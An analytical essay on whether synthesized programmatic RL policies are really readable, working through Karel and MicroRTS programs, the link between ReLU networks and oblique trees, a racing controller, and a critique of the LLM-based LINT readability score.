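The 8 by 8 grid includes the surrounding walls, so Seeder has 6 by 6 free cells. This matches another task on a grid of the same size, which has two chambers six cells high, one three cells wide and the other two, with a wall between them. Karel therefore can't move ten cells in any direction without reaching a wall. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) explains that a blocked move in these tasks makes Karel turn left twice, so it stays in its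 cell and faces the other way.

Karel starts facing east, so the first instruction turns it north. Repeated moves then send it up and down its column. A round trip takes 12 moves: five up, one to turn around, five down, and one to turn around again. Ten moves leave Karel two steps short of a full round trip, which is the same as taking two steps back along its route. If it starts in the third cell from the bottom, it puts down markers in this order:

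| Marker | Cell, counted from the bottom | Karel is facing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Up |
| 2 | 1 | Up |
| 3 | 2 | Down |
| 4 | 4 | Down |
| 5 | 6 | Down |
| 6 | 5 | Up |

Ten more moves bring Karel back to the third cell, facing up, and the column is full. The same thing happens from any starting cell. Karel is in each cell at two points of the round trip, once facing up and once facing down. If the 12 points are numbered in order, each cell has one even-numbered point and one odd-numbered point. Going back two steps at a time takes Karel to all the even points or all the odd ones, so Karel puts exactly one marker in each cell.

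Karel is now on a marker, so the inner "while" loop runs for the first time. Karel turns west, moves one column and turns north again. The new column is empty, so the loop stops and Karel fills this column in the same way. At the west wall, the blocked move turns Karel around, and the same three instructions then take it east past the full columns to the next empty one. It fills all 36 cells in about 600 of the 10,000 allowed actions.

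Much of the program does nothing. The instruction to pick up a marker comes straight after a loop that stops only when there is no marker, so Karel never picks anything up. For the same reason, only the first of the five repetitions can have any effect. The condition of the outer loop is also true every time the program checks it, so the final loop never runs. Without these parts, the program is:

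```
turn left
repeat forever:
    put down a marker
    repeat 10 times: move
    while there is a marker here:
        turn left
        move
        turn right
```

This version is easier to read, but the reader still has to discover why ten moves fill a column. The number 10 looks like a distance, but it works only because of how it relates to the 12-move round trip. If the free columns were five cells high, a round trip would take exactly ten moves, so Karel would return to the marker it had just put down, move to the next column, and fill only a single row. On the original grid, changing the 10 to 8 would make Karel fill three of the six rows. Someone who summarized the program as "fill the grid column by column" would have no reason to expect either result.

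### Rules that the program leaves out

The program also does not contain the rule about walls, and other versions of Karel have different rules. In *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), hitting a wall ends the run. Carvalho and colleagues tested a version of their own tasks with the same rule. A reader might instead assume that Karel simply stops at the wall and keeps facing it. The same program would then behave very differently:

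| Effect of a blocked move | Cells that Seeder fills |
|---|---|
| Karel turns around | All 36 |
| The run ends | 1 |
| Karel stays where it is, facing the wall | At most 7 |

Under the last rule, Karel would go to the top of its column, then move west along the top row until it got stuck in the corner.

Even StairClimber, the program with the highest rating, relies on Karel being turned around at a wall. The program repeats four instructions (turn left, move, turn right, move) until Karel reaches a marker. These clearly take Karel up a staircase one step at a time, but the marker may be on a lower step than the one where Karel starts. In that case, Karel climbs to the top, where a wall turns it around, and the same four instructions then take it down to the marker.

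In their description of the Karel language, Bashir and colleagues do not explain what happens when a move is blocked, and it is unclear whether the participants' tutorial covered this. If it didn't, nobody could have worked out Seeder's route from the program alone.

As with a neural network, a person can carry out each of Seeder's steps by hand without learning what the steps achieve together. But a patient reader with a pencil can find an explanation for Seeder that covers every starting position, which few people could do for a network with thousands of weights.

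### TopOff and the loops that hardly ever run

People did worst on TopOff, although Karel's behaviour in this task is simpler than in Seeder. The program is:

```
move
repeat 10 times:
    if there is a marker here:
        while the right side is clear:
            move
            move
        put down a marker
        while the left side is not clear:
            turn left
            move
            turn left
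            move
            turn right
    move
```

Karel starts in the bottom-left corner, facing east. As it walks along the bottom row, it has the wall on its right and open cells on its left. The first "while" loop runs only if the right side is clear, and the second only if the left side is blocked, so Karel skips both. The program then just makes Karel walk along the row and put down a marker wherever there is one already.

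The one exception is when the last of the ten free cells in the bottom row contains a marker. Near the end of the program, Karel reaches the wall and turns around. In this case it then has open cells on its right, so the first loop runs and takes it back to the starting corner, where it puts down an extra marker.

Nine of the program's lines have no effect during the walk along the row, but a reader can see this only by tracking which way Karel is facing and where the walls are. Someone who assumes those lines have an effect would expect a much more complicated path. This could explain the low score, though Bashir and colleagues do not describe the wrong videos, so there may be other reasons.

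A search that rewards only results has no reason to remove such code. It also can't tell a clear program from an obscure one that performs as well. Carvalho and colleagues found a second Seeder program of seven lines that earned the same reward:

```
while there is no marker here:
    put down a marker
    move
    move
    while there is a marker here:
        turn right
        move
```

It fills Karel's starting row first, again by bouncing off the walls. Whether people would find it easier than the longer version is untested.

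The search had a length limit of 45 symbols. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), by Trivedi and others, allowed up to 100, and some of its programs repeated "pick up a marker, move" many times instead of using a loop. One StairClimber program began with five turns (left, right, left, left, right) that were equivalent to a single left turn. A length limit prevents some of this padding, but Seeder and TopOff both contain code that has no effect, even though they had one.

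### Turning a network into a tree

Seeder and TopOff contain almost no numbers, but other synthesized policies consist mostly of numbers, which makes them much more like neural networks.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which replace a negative weighted sum with zero. Here is a made-up network with two such units, which sets the force on a cart from the angle and turning speed of its pole:

```
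unit 1 = angle + speed,      or 0 if that is negative
unit 2 = angle - 2 × speed,  or 0 if that is negative
force  = 4 × unit 1 - 3 × unit 2 + 1
```

Each unit is either on (positive) or off (zero), which gives four combinations. Within each combination, the force is an ordinary weighted sum of the angle and the speed. When both units are on, for instance, it is 4 × (angle + speed) − 3 × (angle − 2 × speed) + 1, which simplifies to angle + 10 × speed + 1. The whole network can therefore take the form of an oblique tree with four leaves:

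```
if angle + speed > 0:
    if angle - 2 × speed > 0:
        force = angle + 10 × speed + 1
    else:
        force = 4 × angle + 4 × speed + 1
else:
    if angle - 2 × speed > 0:
        force = -3 × angle + 6 × speed + 1
    else:
        force = 1
```

With an angle of 0.3 and a speed of 0.1, the units output 0.4 and 0.1, and the network's force is 1.6 − 0.3 + 1 = 2.3. The tree uses its first leaf and gets the same force, 0.3 + 1 + 1 = 2.3.

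If the policy chose between pushing left and pushing right instead of setting a force, the first and third leaves would each need another test of whether the sum was positive. The sum is always positive in the other two leaves, so the tree would have six leaves.

Each extra unit can double the number of combinations, so a network with n units can divide the possible states into as many as 2ⁿ regions. Ten units give up to 1,024 regions and twenty give more than a million. The actual number is smaller when there are few inputs, because some combinations can't occur. For a single layer of n units with four inputs, as in CartPole, the largest possible number of regions is

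1 + n + C(n, 2) + C(n, 3) + C(n, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. This comes to 386 for ten units and about 679,000 for 64. A layer of 64 units takes only 320 numbers to write down, so the network is by far the shorter text.

In networks with several layers, the later tests also change from branch to branch. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) gives an example with two inputs and one unit in each layer. The second unit tests whether −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 is at least zero when the first unit is off, and whether −3x₂ + 8 is at least zero when the first is on. A reader has to work out what the second unit does separately for each state of the first.

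### What the equivalence proves

Lee and Jaakkola prove that oblique trees and what they call "locally constant" networks can represent exactly the same functions. The output of a locally constant network depends only on which of its ReLU units are on, not on how large those units' outputs are. In the simplest version, a table lists the network's output for each on-off pattern.

The proof works in both directions. A tree becomes a network with one unit for each test and a table filled in from the leaves. A network becomes a tree in which each level uses one unit as its test. A network with M units can therefore represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves and 2ᴹ − 1 tests.

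The theorem does not cover the output of an ordinary ReLU network, which can change gradually as the inputs change. A tree with one fixed answer per leaf can only jump between a limited number of answers. The cart example avoids this limit by putting a formula in each leaf.

Lee and Jaakkola use the result to suggest converting their networks into trees for interpretability. But Bashir and colleagues cite the same theorem, along with a 2023 paper by Orfanos and Lelis, to argue that if oblique trees are interpretable, ReLU networks must be too. They take this as a reason to doubt that oblique trees are readable. The argument matters for much of the field, because they count several well-known methods, including that of Verma and colleagues, as searches over oblique trees.

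Their argument counts against the claim that every oblique tree is readable, but not against the claim that a particular small tree is, because the matching network is small too. A person could read either a tree with a single test or the corresponding network with a single unit. Bashir and colleagues partly accept this. They expect people with general programming experience to struggle with chains of weighted sums, but say that experts might be able to interpret oblique trees that are small and sparse (with most weights zero). They did not test oblique trees on anyone.

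Two policies can also represent the same function but differ in how easy they are to read. The long and short versions of Seeder above fill the grid in the same way, but the short one is clearly easier to follow. *What do we even know about interpretability?* reports a controlled experiment in which people used the same model in two logically equivalent forms. One form listed combinations of conditions, any of which was enough for a "yes", and the other added up points to give a score. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. So proving that two models are logically equivalent does not show that people will use them in the same way.

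### Deep trees and impossible leaves

Lee and Jaakkola's experiments show how large a tree can become when it is built for accuracy. They predicted the properties of molecules, most often from 2,048 yes-or-no features per molecule, and tried depths from 2 to 12. At depth 12, the network's tests need about 25,000 numbers, while the equivalent tree has 4,095 tests with up to 2,048 weights each, which could total more than eight million numbers. On one large data set, accuracy on new molecules kept rising with depth, so a researcher choosing for accuracy would have picked the deeper trees.

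Ordinary decision trees grow just as fast. A complete binary tree of depth 12 uses only 12 tests for each decision but contains 4,095 in total. Reading them all once would take almost three hours at 2.5 seconds per test, a rough estimate for a single comparison based on Bettman and colleagues' timings. The reader would still have to remember how the parts fit together.

Oblique tests also make it hard to tell which leaves of a tree are reachable. In an ordinary tree, a reader can easily see that no state reaches a leaf requiring a speed both above 5 and below 3. In an oblique tree, the contradiction may involve several weighted sums. Suppose a tree has two inputs and applies the same three oblique tests on every path. It has eight leaves, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one leaf is unreachable. To find out which, the reader has to solve a set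 of inequalities. A computer can do this easily, but then the reader is relying on a tool to inspect the tree, much as they would for a network.

### A racing controller with six unexplained numbers

The best-known example of a readable synthesized policy is probably the car-racing program by Verma and colleagues. In plain notation:

```
if the track position is between -0.001 and 0.001
then target = 0.44
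else target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  × (target - latest engine speed)
             + 0.01  × (sum of the recent gaps between target and engine speed)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed - latest engine speed)
```

The original notation is harder to read. *LINT* (Bashir, 2024) reprints the program as an example of a policy that others had assumed to be interpretable. Its caption has to define two functions, "peek" and "fold", before most readers could start to follow the program.

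Control engineers would recognize the standard feedback formula, because Verma and colleagues specified its structure in advance. They left the numbers to the search.

The controller's behaviour depends heavily on those numbers. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.40 and the target is 0.44, the first line of the formula contributes 0.159, while the second, which adds up the last five gaps, contributes only 0.002. If the engine speed then rises from 0.40 to 0.41 in one step, the first line falls to 0.119, but the third becomes −0.488, and the total is about −0.37. The controller outputs a negative acceleration even though the engine is still below its target speed. Someone who reads the program as "aim for 0.44 near the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere" would miss that it often reacts most strongly to sudden changes.

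A reader can't tell from the calculations why the last constant is 48.79 instead of 40 or 60, or what the car would do with a different value. Verma and colleagues' method chooses constants that make the program imitate a trained neural network as closely as possible. So the immediate reason for 48.79 is that it matched the network's behaviour, and the reasons for that behaviour are still inside the network. The program also doesn't show how often the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, so a reader can't tell whether the 0.44 target is the normal case or a rare one.

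The controller is still much easier to inspect than the network it imitates. It has a known structure, it uses two sensors, and anyone with a calculator can do the sums above. An engineer could replace 48.79 with 50 and run the simulator to see what happens. A reader can work out from the program what each number does in a given situation, but has to run experiments to learn whether that number is a sensible choice.

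There is little direct evidence on how awkward numbers affect people. The experiment in *What do we even know about interpretability?* also made the score's points look more complicated by using non-integer values. People then behaved much as they had with the list of conditions, which had led to less reliance and fewer serious errors. Awkward numbers may therefore make people more cautious, which is different from helping them understand the model.

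### When the program form stops helping

The evidence behind these failures is uneven. Some of them have support from experiments with people, but most rest on worked examples or mathematical arguments:

| The program form stops helping when... | Tested or argued | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| much of the code has no effect | Tested on people | Useless code lowered the MicroRTS ratings by 0.5 and 0.7 points. Correct answers also fell, but not by a statistically clear amount. |
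| a tree has too many leaves to take in | Tested on people, but only with small trees | In Piltaver and colleagues' experiment, trees with more leaves seemed harder, but the largest had 11. Anything about hundreds of leaves is an extrapolation. |
| the purpose emerges only from how nested loops interact with the surroundings | Argued | The Seeder trace. Its low rating fits, but the five Karel programs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. |
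| an instruction depends on a rule outside the program | Argued | Seeder fills 36 cells, 1 cell or at most 7, depending on the rule for walls. |
| the tests are weighted sums of many features | Argued | The equivalence with networks, and the growth to as many as 2ⁿ regions. |
| the constants come from fitting and have no stated meaning | Argued for control policies | The racing controller. The experiment with non-integer points used a different kind of model. |

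No experiment has found the point at which any of these problems makes a program as hard to inspect as a network. To find it, researchers would have to give some people a synthesized program and others a network for the same task, with the same tools and time. Bashir and colleagues came closest to a proper test in the MicroRTS study, where they changed only the useless code and kept the program's behaviour the same. Researchers could test the other conditions in the same way, for example by giving one group the full Seeder program and another the shortened version, or by telling only half the readers what happens at a wall.

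*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* re-examined three well-known benchmarks, including the car-racing simulator and Karel, and found that neural networks could match or beat programs in unfamiliar situations after a few changes to the networks' training. This weakens a possible argument for accepting an unreadable program, which is that programmatic policies have a reputation for coping better than networks with such situations.

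## Scoring readability with language models

Bashir and colleagues ran their Karel and MicroRTS studies to find out whether an automatic score, LINT (short for "LLM-based interpretability"), could replace human readers. They assume that a program is readable if someone can describe its behaviour in ordinary language well enough for someone else to rebuild it. To compute the score, language models write the description and rebuild the program from it.

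### From program to description and back

The calculation has four steps:

1. An "explainer" model receives the program and a description of the policy language, and writes an account of what the agent will do. Its instructions forbid programming terms and line-by-line directions.
2. A "verifier" model checks the account for jargon and step-by-step instructions. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new account.
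3. A "reconstructor" model receives the account and the description of the language, but not the original program, and writes a program of its own.
4. A computer runs both programs and compares their behaviour.

Without the restrictions, the explainer could list every weight of a neural network, and the reconstructor could copy them into a new network that nobody understands. In an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, the explainer sometimes wrote phrases such as "after a nested for-loop" despite its instructions, so the method includes a verifier.

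Bashir and colleagues compare behaviour in two ways:

action agreement = (1/|S|) × Σ [π(s) = π′(s)]

return difference = (1/|S₀|) × Σ |R(π, s) − R(π′, s)|

Here π is the original program and π′ the rebuilt one. S is the set of states the original program passes through, and the square bracket is 1 if both programs choose the same action in state s and 0 otherwise. S₀ is the set of starting positions, and R is the total reward a program earns from one of them. If the programs agree in 13 of 20 states, the action agreement is 0.65. If there is only one starting position, and the original earns 1 from it and the rebuilt program earns 0.25, the return difference is 0.75. Identical programs have an agreement of 1 and a return difference of 0. The LINT scores below are action agreements, averaged over repeated runs because the models' output varies.

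LINT doesn't measure a language model's perplexity, although Kohler and colleagues describe it that way. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to each successive piece of a text, and it is low when the text is predictable. LINT doesn't use these probabilities. Kohler and colleagues also object, fairly, that querying language models is too slow for large experiments. Each run of LINT needs at least three queries, so scoring their 40,000 policies five times each would take at least 600,000 queries.

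### Rebuilding the Maze program

In the Maze task, Karel has to find a marker. The synthesized program is on the left and one of the rebuilt programs is on the right:

```
ORIGINAL                               REBUILT

while there is no marker here:         while there is no marker here:
    if the right is clear:                 if the right is clear:
        turn right                             turn right
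    else:                                      move
        while the front is blocked:        else if the front is clear:
            turn left                          move
    move                                   else:

turn left
```

According to the explainer, Karel turns right whenever the way to the right is clear, and otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear and then moves forward.

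The two programs look different but always do the same thing. The only case that needs checking is when Karel's right and front are both blocked. The original keeps turning left until the front is clear, while the rebuilt program turns left once and then checks the right side again. After a left turn, the wall that was in front of Karel is on its right, so Karel can't turn back and either moves ahead or turns left again. This reconstruction therefore had an action agreement of 1.

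Despite that score, the account was incomplete, because it does not clearly state that Karel moves after turning right. Someone who followed it literally in an open space could have Karel turn right forever, since the right side would always be clear. The reconstructor added the missing move. Other attempts scored lower, and the average for Maze was 0.626.

Action agreement can also hide a misreading. In one MicroRTS example, the original program gives the order to train workers priority over other orders by placing it in an inner loop. The rebuilt program places it in the outer loop, where it loses that priority. The two programs still behaved identically, because early in the game the player cannot afford or carry out the competing orders. Someone who relied on the description to edit the program could be surprised by the result, for instance after lowering the price of a building.

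### Padded programs

The first test of LINT used no human readers. Bashir and colleagues added useless code to programs and checked whether the score fell. They used 20 MicroRTS policies and the five Karel programs, with two amounts of padding:

| | Original | Some padding | More padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS: lines added | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| MicroRTS: action agreement | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.578 |
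| MicroRTS: return difference | 0.880 | 0.951 | 1.031 |
| Karel: lines added | 0 | 2–3 | 5–6 |
| Karel: action agreement | 0.327 | 0.182 | 0.088 |
| Karel: return difference | 0.750 | 1.026 | 1.071 |

Every step was statistically clear except the last one for return in Karel.

This shows that padding changes the score, but padding would change a line count every time, so the test gives no reason to prefer LINT to counting lines.

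The Karel averages also depend on very few programs. FourCorners, Seeder and TopOff scored only 0.012, 0.016 and 0.046 before padding, so nearly all of the drop must come from StairClimber and Maze. Those two averaged 0.78 without padding and can have averaged no more than 0.22 with the heavier padding. Five or six useless lines were enough to make GPT-4, the model used in all these experiments, fail on programs it had described fairly well. No one tested the padded programs on people, so it is unclear whether human readers would have had as much trouble.

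A score also needs a baseline. Many orders in MicroRTS just send workers to collect resources, so two quite different strategies can agree most of the time. The earlier version of the work compared each policy with another picked at random from the same pool, and they agreed on 73.3% of actions. The rebuilt programs reached 94.5% without padding, 86.6% with some and 73.2% with more, so the description with the heavier padding was no more useful than picking another policy at random.

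That version generated five programs from each description and kept the best result, whereas the later one averages its runs. This change probably explains most of the difference between 0.945 and 0.721, although the two versions also sampled their policies differently. The later paper does not repeat the comparison with a random policy. If the old baseline still roughly applies, the average reconstruction of an unpadded program was about as close to the original as another policy from the pool.

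The earlier version had a second control, in which GPT-4 was given no description and asked only to write a program that plays well. These programs had the same result (win, draw or loss) as the originals in 42% of matches, compared with 84% for programs rebuilt from a description. The descriptions therefore carried information about the policies.

LINT also gave a score of 1 to each of ten plain C programs and 0 to each of ten winners of the contest for unreadable code. One winner lists subsets of a set of items and keeps track of them by flipping a bit in an item's first letter. The explainer described this as switching items from "normal" to "greater than normal", and the reconstructor could not interpret that description.

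### Agreement with people

The comparison with human readers is a harder test. In Karel, LINT correlated at 0.447 with people's ratings and at 0.204 with whether they chose the right video. In MicroRTS, the correlations were 0.278 and 0.126. All four correlations are statistically significant.

These correlations are low partly because LINT gives each program one score for all its readers, while readers of the same program often gave different answers. A calculation from the published percentages shows that even the best possible score of this kind would have a correlation of only about 0.31 with correct answers in Karel and 0.15 in MicroRTS. LINT did fairly well against those limits, but it is still a weak predictor of whether a particular person will understand a program.

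LINT ranked the five Karel programs almost as people did, but it scored Seeder slightly above FourCorners, which people rated higher. Bashir and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter in practice. In MicroRTS, the second program's LINT score clearly fell when they padded it, from 0.835 to 0.695. The first program's score fell only from 0.754 to 0.712, which is within the margin of error, though people's ratings of that program fell by half a point.

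The lowest scores are suspiciously low. Karel has only five actions, and Seeder mostly moves. A program that did nothing but move would match at least a third of Seeder's actions if the two ran side by side, yet the rebuilt programs matched 1.6%. This suggests that many of them stopped almost at once or did not run at all. Karel's notation is strict, and several of the reconstructor's instructions cover where to put brackets and spaces. Bashir and colleagues do not report how many rebuilt programs failed because of notation errors, so some of the low scores may reflect trouble with the notation rather than the description.

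LINT scores from different languages are not comparable either. People rated TopOff and the padded version of the second MicroRTS program almost the same, with averages of 3.09 and 3.19, but their LINT scores were 0.046 and 0.695.

### Does counting lines do worse?

Bashir and colleagues argue that LINT is needed because line counts and similar measures fail. Their own table allows a direct comparison. The correlations below are calculated from the averages they publish, with line count reversed so that a positive number means shorter programs did better:

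| Programs | Compared with | LINT | Line count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karel (5) | Average rating | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Karel (5) | Share of correct answers | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| MicroRTS (4) | Average rating | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MicroRTS (4) | Share of correct answers | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Both languages (9) | Average rating | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Both languages and C (15) | Rating, assumed for C | 0.96 | −0.28 |

These are rank correlations, so they depend only on the order of the programs. They are also fragile because there are so few programs. A random ordering would reach even the 0.90 for Karel about one time in 24.

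Within each policy language, line count separates the easier programs from the harder ones in the same way as LINT. The two Karel programs that people rated highest have 5 and 7 lines, and the other three have 12 to 14. The original MicroRTS programs have 11 lines, and the padded ones have 23. In Karel, LINT follows people's ratings more closely than line count does, mainly because TopOff is the longest program but not the lowest rated. Line count follows the correct answers more closely, because people understood TopOff least. The correlation with each person's answers is 0.25 for line count and 0.20 for LINT in Karel, and 0.13 for both in MicroRTS.

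Line count fails only when the comparison includes the C programs, whose ratings are assumed. The contest winners have 4 to 9 lines and the plain versions 11 to 18, so the shorter programs are the less readable ones. Line count can therefore mislead when someone has compressed code on purpose. A search algorithm that writes programs in a small policy language has little room to compress them this way. These studies provide no good evidence that LINT is better than line count for comparing policies within one such language.

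### Asking a model for a score

Bashir and colleagues tried a simpler method, asking GPT-4 to score each program's readability from 0 to 1 based on the clarity of its code and behaviour. In Karel, the scores correlated at 0.02 with people's ratings and −0.03 with their answers. In MicroRTS, the correlations were −0.16 and −0.07. GPT-4 gave the two easier Karel programs the same average score as the three harder ones, 0.70. It also scored both MicroRTS programs higher after padding, with the first rising from 0.39 to 0.64.

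Bashir and colleagues conclude that the detour through a description is essential. That is true of GPT-4 with this prompt, but later models do better on ordinary code. Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, compared ten models under several kinds of prompt and found moderate but variable agreement with human ratings. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, took the best simple prompt from that work and gave it to two much newer models. They used six collections of code, with 1,100 human-rated samples in total:

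| Method | Average correlation with human ratings | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, asked directly | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| A formula from 2011 with three measures | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Line count (reversed) | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Wang and Barr's own model | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

The new models clearly beat line count on average, but the 2011 formula, which uses length, vocabulary and the variety of symbols, did as well as either of them. Wang and Barr's own model is a weighted sum of 11 measures. Some are simple, such as the length of the longest line, and five depend on how hard certain parts of the code are for a small language model to predict. Wang and Barr used all six collections to help choose the measures, so their model's lead may shrink on new code.

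The directly prompted models were much better at detecting deliberate damage. Wang and Barr degraded real Java and Python code in 13 ways, for example by scrambling names or inserting irrelevant code. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.5% of the damaged Java samples and 92.7% of the Python ones lower than the originals. For inserted code, the figures were 100% and 96.1%. So the mistake that GPT-4 made with the padded MicroRTS programs is now rare, at least in common programming languages.

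Subtle differences in readability are harder for language models to score. In one example, 121 people gave three lines of Java an average of 2.6 out of 5, which put them among the least readable in their collection. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same lines 18 out of 20, even though it pointed out a one-letter name, unexplained true-or-false values and a very long final line. Researchers choosing between two synthesized policies usually face subtle differences, since neither program has been damaged on purpose.

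Direct scores also vary between repeats. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) found some variation in 9% to 15% of cases. Human ratings are also inconsistent. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) reports that people disagreed about readability even after assessing specific features of the code. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) used a language model to predict individual developers' ratings from a few examples. The language model did worse than an older model based on features of the code, and up to a third of the human ratings contradicted each other.

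### Who the reader is supposed to be

All these methods use a language model in place of a human reader. Bashir and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner does, so a program with a high LINT score could still be unreadable to a beginner trying to learn from it. A program could also score low even though experts can follow it, if the model cannot describe it. The choice of model also determines how much thought goes into reading the program, and a busy engineer may give it less.

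Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, tested whether a prompt can change the reader a model assumes, using the Java methods from Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment. They measured in several ways whether a model understands a piece of code. In one, the model answered the same questions as the human participants. In another, the model summarized the code 50 times, and the researchers took consistent summaries as a sign of understanding.

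They then checked whether the models understood the same code as people. Nine models answered the questions. Given one case in which a person understood the code and one in which a person did not, the chance that a model did better on the first was between 47% and 59%, where guessing gives 50%. The F1 score, another common measure, reached 73%, the same as calling every piece of code understandable would have scored. For professional developers, the chance was up to 74% with the best combination of model and method, but this is probably too high because it comes from the most favourable cut-off and a small group. For bachelor's and master's students, the results stayed near guessing. Instructions such as "You are a bachelor's student" did not reliably help, and sometimes made the match worse.

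These were older models, up to GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at playing a role. Until someone shows that they are, a LINT score is best treated as an estimate of how readable a program is to an experienced programmer.

Summaries can also be consistent but wrong. LINT has some protection against this, because a wrong description should lead to a program that behaves differently from the original. This is an advantage over methods that judge only the description.

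### Instructions that give away the answer

LINT is meant to pass only ordinary language from one model to the other, but the MicroRTS prompts also give the two models a shared convention. The explainer must describe orders inside an inner loop as having the highest priority, and the reconstructor must place the orders with the highest priority in the innermost loops. The word "priority" can therefore convey the program's structure without the verifier catching it, because the verifier checks only for jargon and line-by-line instructions. A person who read the same description would learn which orders come first, but not how to express that in the program.

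Another hint in the reconstructor's instructions, that "if" statements are rarely needed, may have affected the padding test. The hint fits the two original programs in the user study, which have no "if" statements, but most of the padding consists of them. For example, a padded program might order its workers to train heavy units, which has no effect because workers can't train units. If the reconstructor keeps the order but drops the condition that limits it to workers, the barracks will start training heavy units and the program's behaviour will change. Some of the fall in MicroRTS scores could therefore come from this hint rather than the padding itself.

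The restrictions on the explainer matter just as much for policies that contain numbers. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a program that decides which job a factory should do next. One of its rules adds up five features with weights such as 0.79 and −1.84, and gives priority to the job with the most work left if the total is above zero. In words, the rule favours that job when many operations are available and their lengths vary little. This description is natural but omits the weights, so a reconstructor would have to guess them. If the explainer is allowed to list the weights, the reconstructor can copy the rule exactly, but the rule then counts as readable only if the verifier treats the list of numbers as a description rather than as programming instructions. Bashir and colleagues expect LINT to give weighted sums low scores, but did not test any.

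The same paper uses a language model only to explain its program and leaves studies with people to future work. It suggests checking that an explanation mentions only things in the program and gets the sign of each weight right. This check would catch some false statements, but an explanation could pass it and still not help a reader.

A similar method scores descriptions of parts of neural networks. One model describes what makes a part active, and another uses the description to predict that part's activity on new text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that most of the variation in these scores comes from how the process is set up. No one has measured this for LINT, but the change from the best of five attempts to an average suggests that its set-up also matters a great deal.

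### Stronger models and unreadable programs

LINT's low scores for hard programs partly reflect GPT-4's limits. A stronger explainer might trace Seeder's route, or recognize and omit the nine lines of TopOff that do nothing during the walk along the row. The reconstructor would then produce a program that behaves correctly, and the score would approach 1 even though the original programs would be no easier for people to read.

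There are signs that models have reached this point. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), published by 404 Media in October, reports that AI now easily rebuilds the source code of video games from the finished programs, a task that used to be extremely slow and difficult. Hardly anyone can read a finished game's machine code, so if models can turn it back into source code, their ability to rebuild a program is poor evidence that people can read that program. The comparison is not exact, because someone rebuilding a game can test each attempt against the original and try again, while LINT's reconstructor has only a description in ordinary language.

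In *RevengeBench* (2026), language-model agents watched programs act, without seeing their code, and tried to write programs that behaved the same way. They recovered a substantial part of the behaviour, though far from all of it. A reconstructor with this ability could fill gaps in a vague description, as GPT-4 did on a small scale with the missing move in Maze.

A low return difference is especially easy to achieve this way. If the explainer writes only that Karel puts a marker in every cell, a capable model can write its own program for the task and earn the full reward. The return difference would then be zero, a perfect result, even though the description contains nothing about how the original program works. Action agreement is stricter, because a different route across the grid would lower it. Each new model would also need the earlier control, in which the reconstructor works without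 a description, to show how much of the score comes from the description.

Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT as a training target. They compare it with BLEU, which measures how much machine translations overlap with human ones and is also unsuitable as a target. A search that rewarded high LINT scores could favour programs that the explainer describes in a way only another model can use. They do suggest that a later measure of this kind could help choose which of several working programs to show a user. That would exploit errors in the score less than a search over thousands of candidates, but it would still favour programs that the score overrates.

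Researchers could test how much of this has already happened by running LINT with a current model on the nine Karel and MicroRTS programs that people have rated and answered questions about. If TopOff now scored close to 1, its score would no longer reflect the difficulty that people had with it.

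## Finding and fixing faults in a readable policy

A person who can describe what a policy does may still be unable to repair it. Repair requires noticing that something is wrong, finding the responsible code, changing it, and checking that nothing else broke.

Noticing a failure is easy to confuse with finding the fault that caused it. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) borrows this distinction from software engineering. A failure is a visible decision that is not good enough, such as a car braking too late. A fault is the error behind it, such as a wrong threshold. A person can notice a failure without finding the fault, or find a fault that has not yet caused a failure.

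| Step | What the person does | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Decides whether the policy has a fault | How often they flag faulty policies, and how often they flag sound ones by mistake |
| Locate | Marks the responsible code | The share of known faults they find (recall), and the share of their reports that are real faults (precision) |
| Change | Edits the code | Whether the policy now does what they intended |
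| Check | Accepts or rejects the edit | How often they accept good edits and reject harmful ones |

### Scoring an edit

To score an edit, a researcher can divide the test states into a set T, where the policy should now act differently, and a set K, where it should keep its old action. If π is the original policy, π′ the edited one and a*(s) the right action in state s, then:

success rate = (1/|T|) × Σ [π′(s) = a*(s)], summed over T

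side effects = (1/|K|) × Σ [π′(s) ≠ π(s)], summed over K

As in the LINT formulas, a square bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not.

Suppose a car brakes when an obstacle is closer than 10 metres, and an engineer wants it to brake at 20 metres on wet roads. T contains 100 wet-road states with an obstacle between 10 and 20 metres away. K contains 900 other states, including 180 dry-road states with an obstacle in the same range. If the engineer changes the 10 to 20, the success rate is 100%, but the car also brakes in the 180 dry-road states, so the side effects are 20%. Adding a separate 20-metre rule for wet roads would give the same success rate with no side effects.

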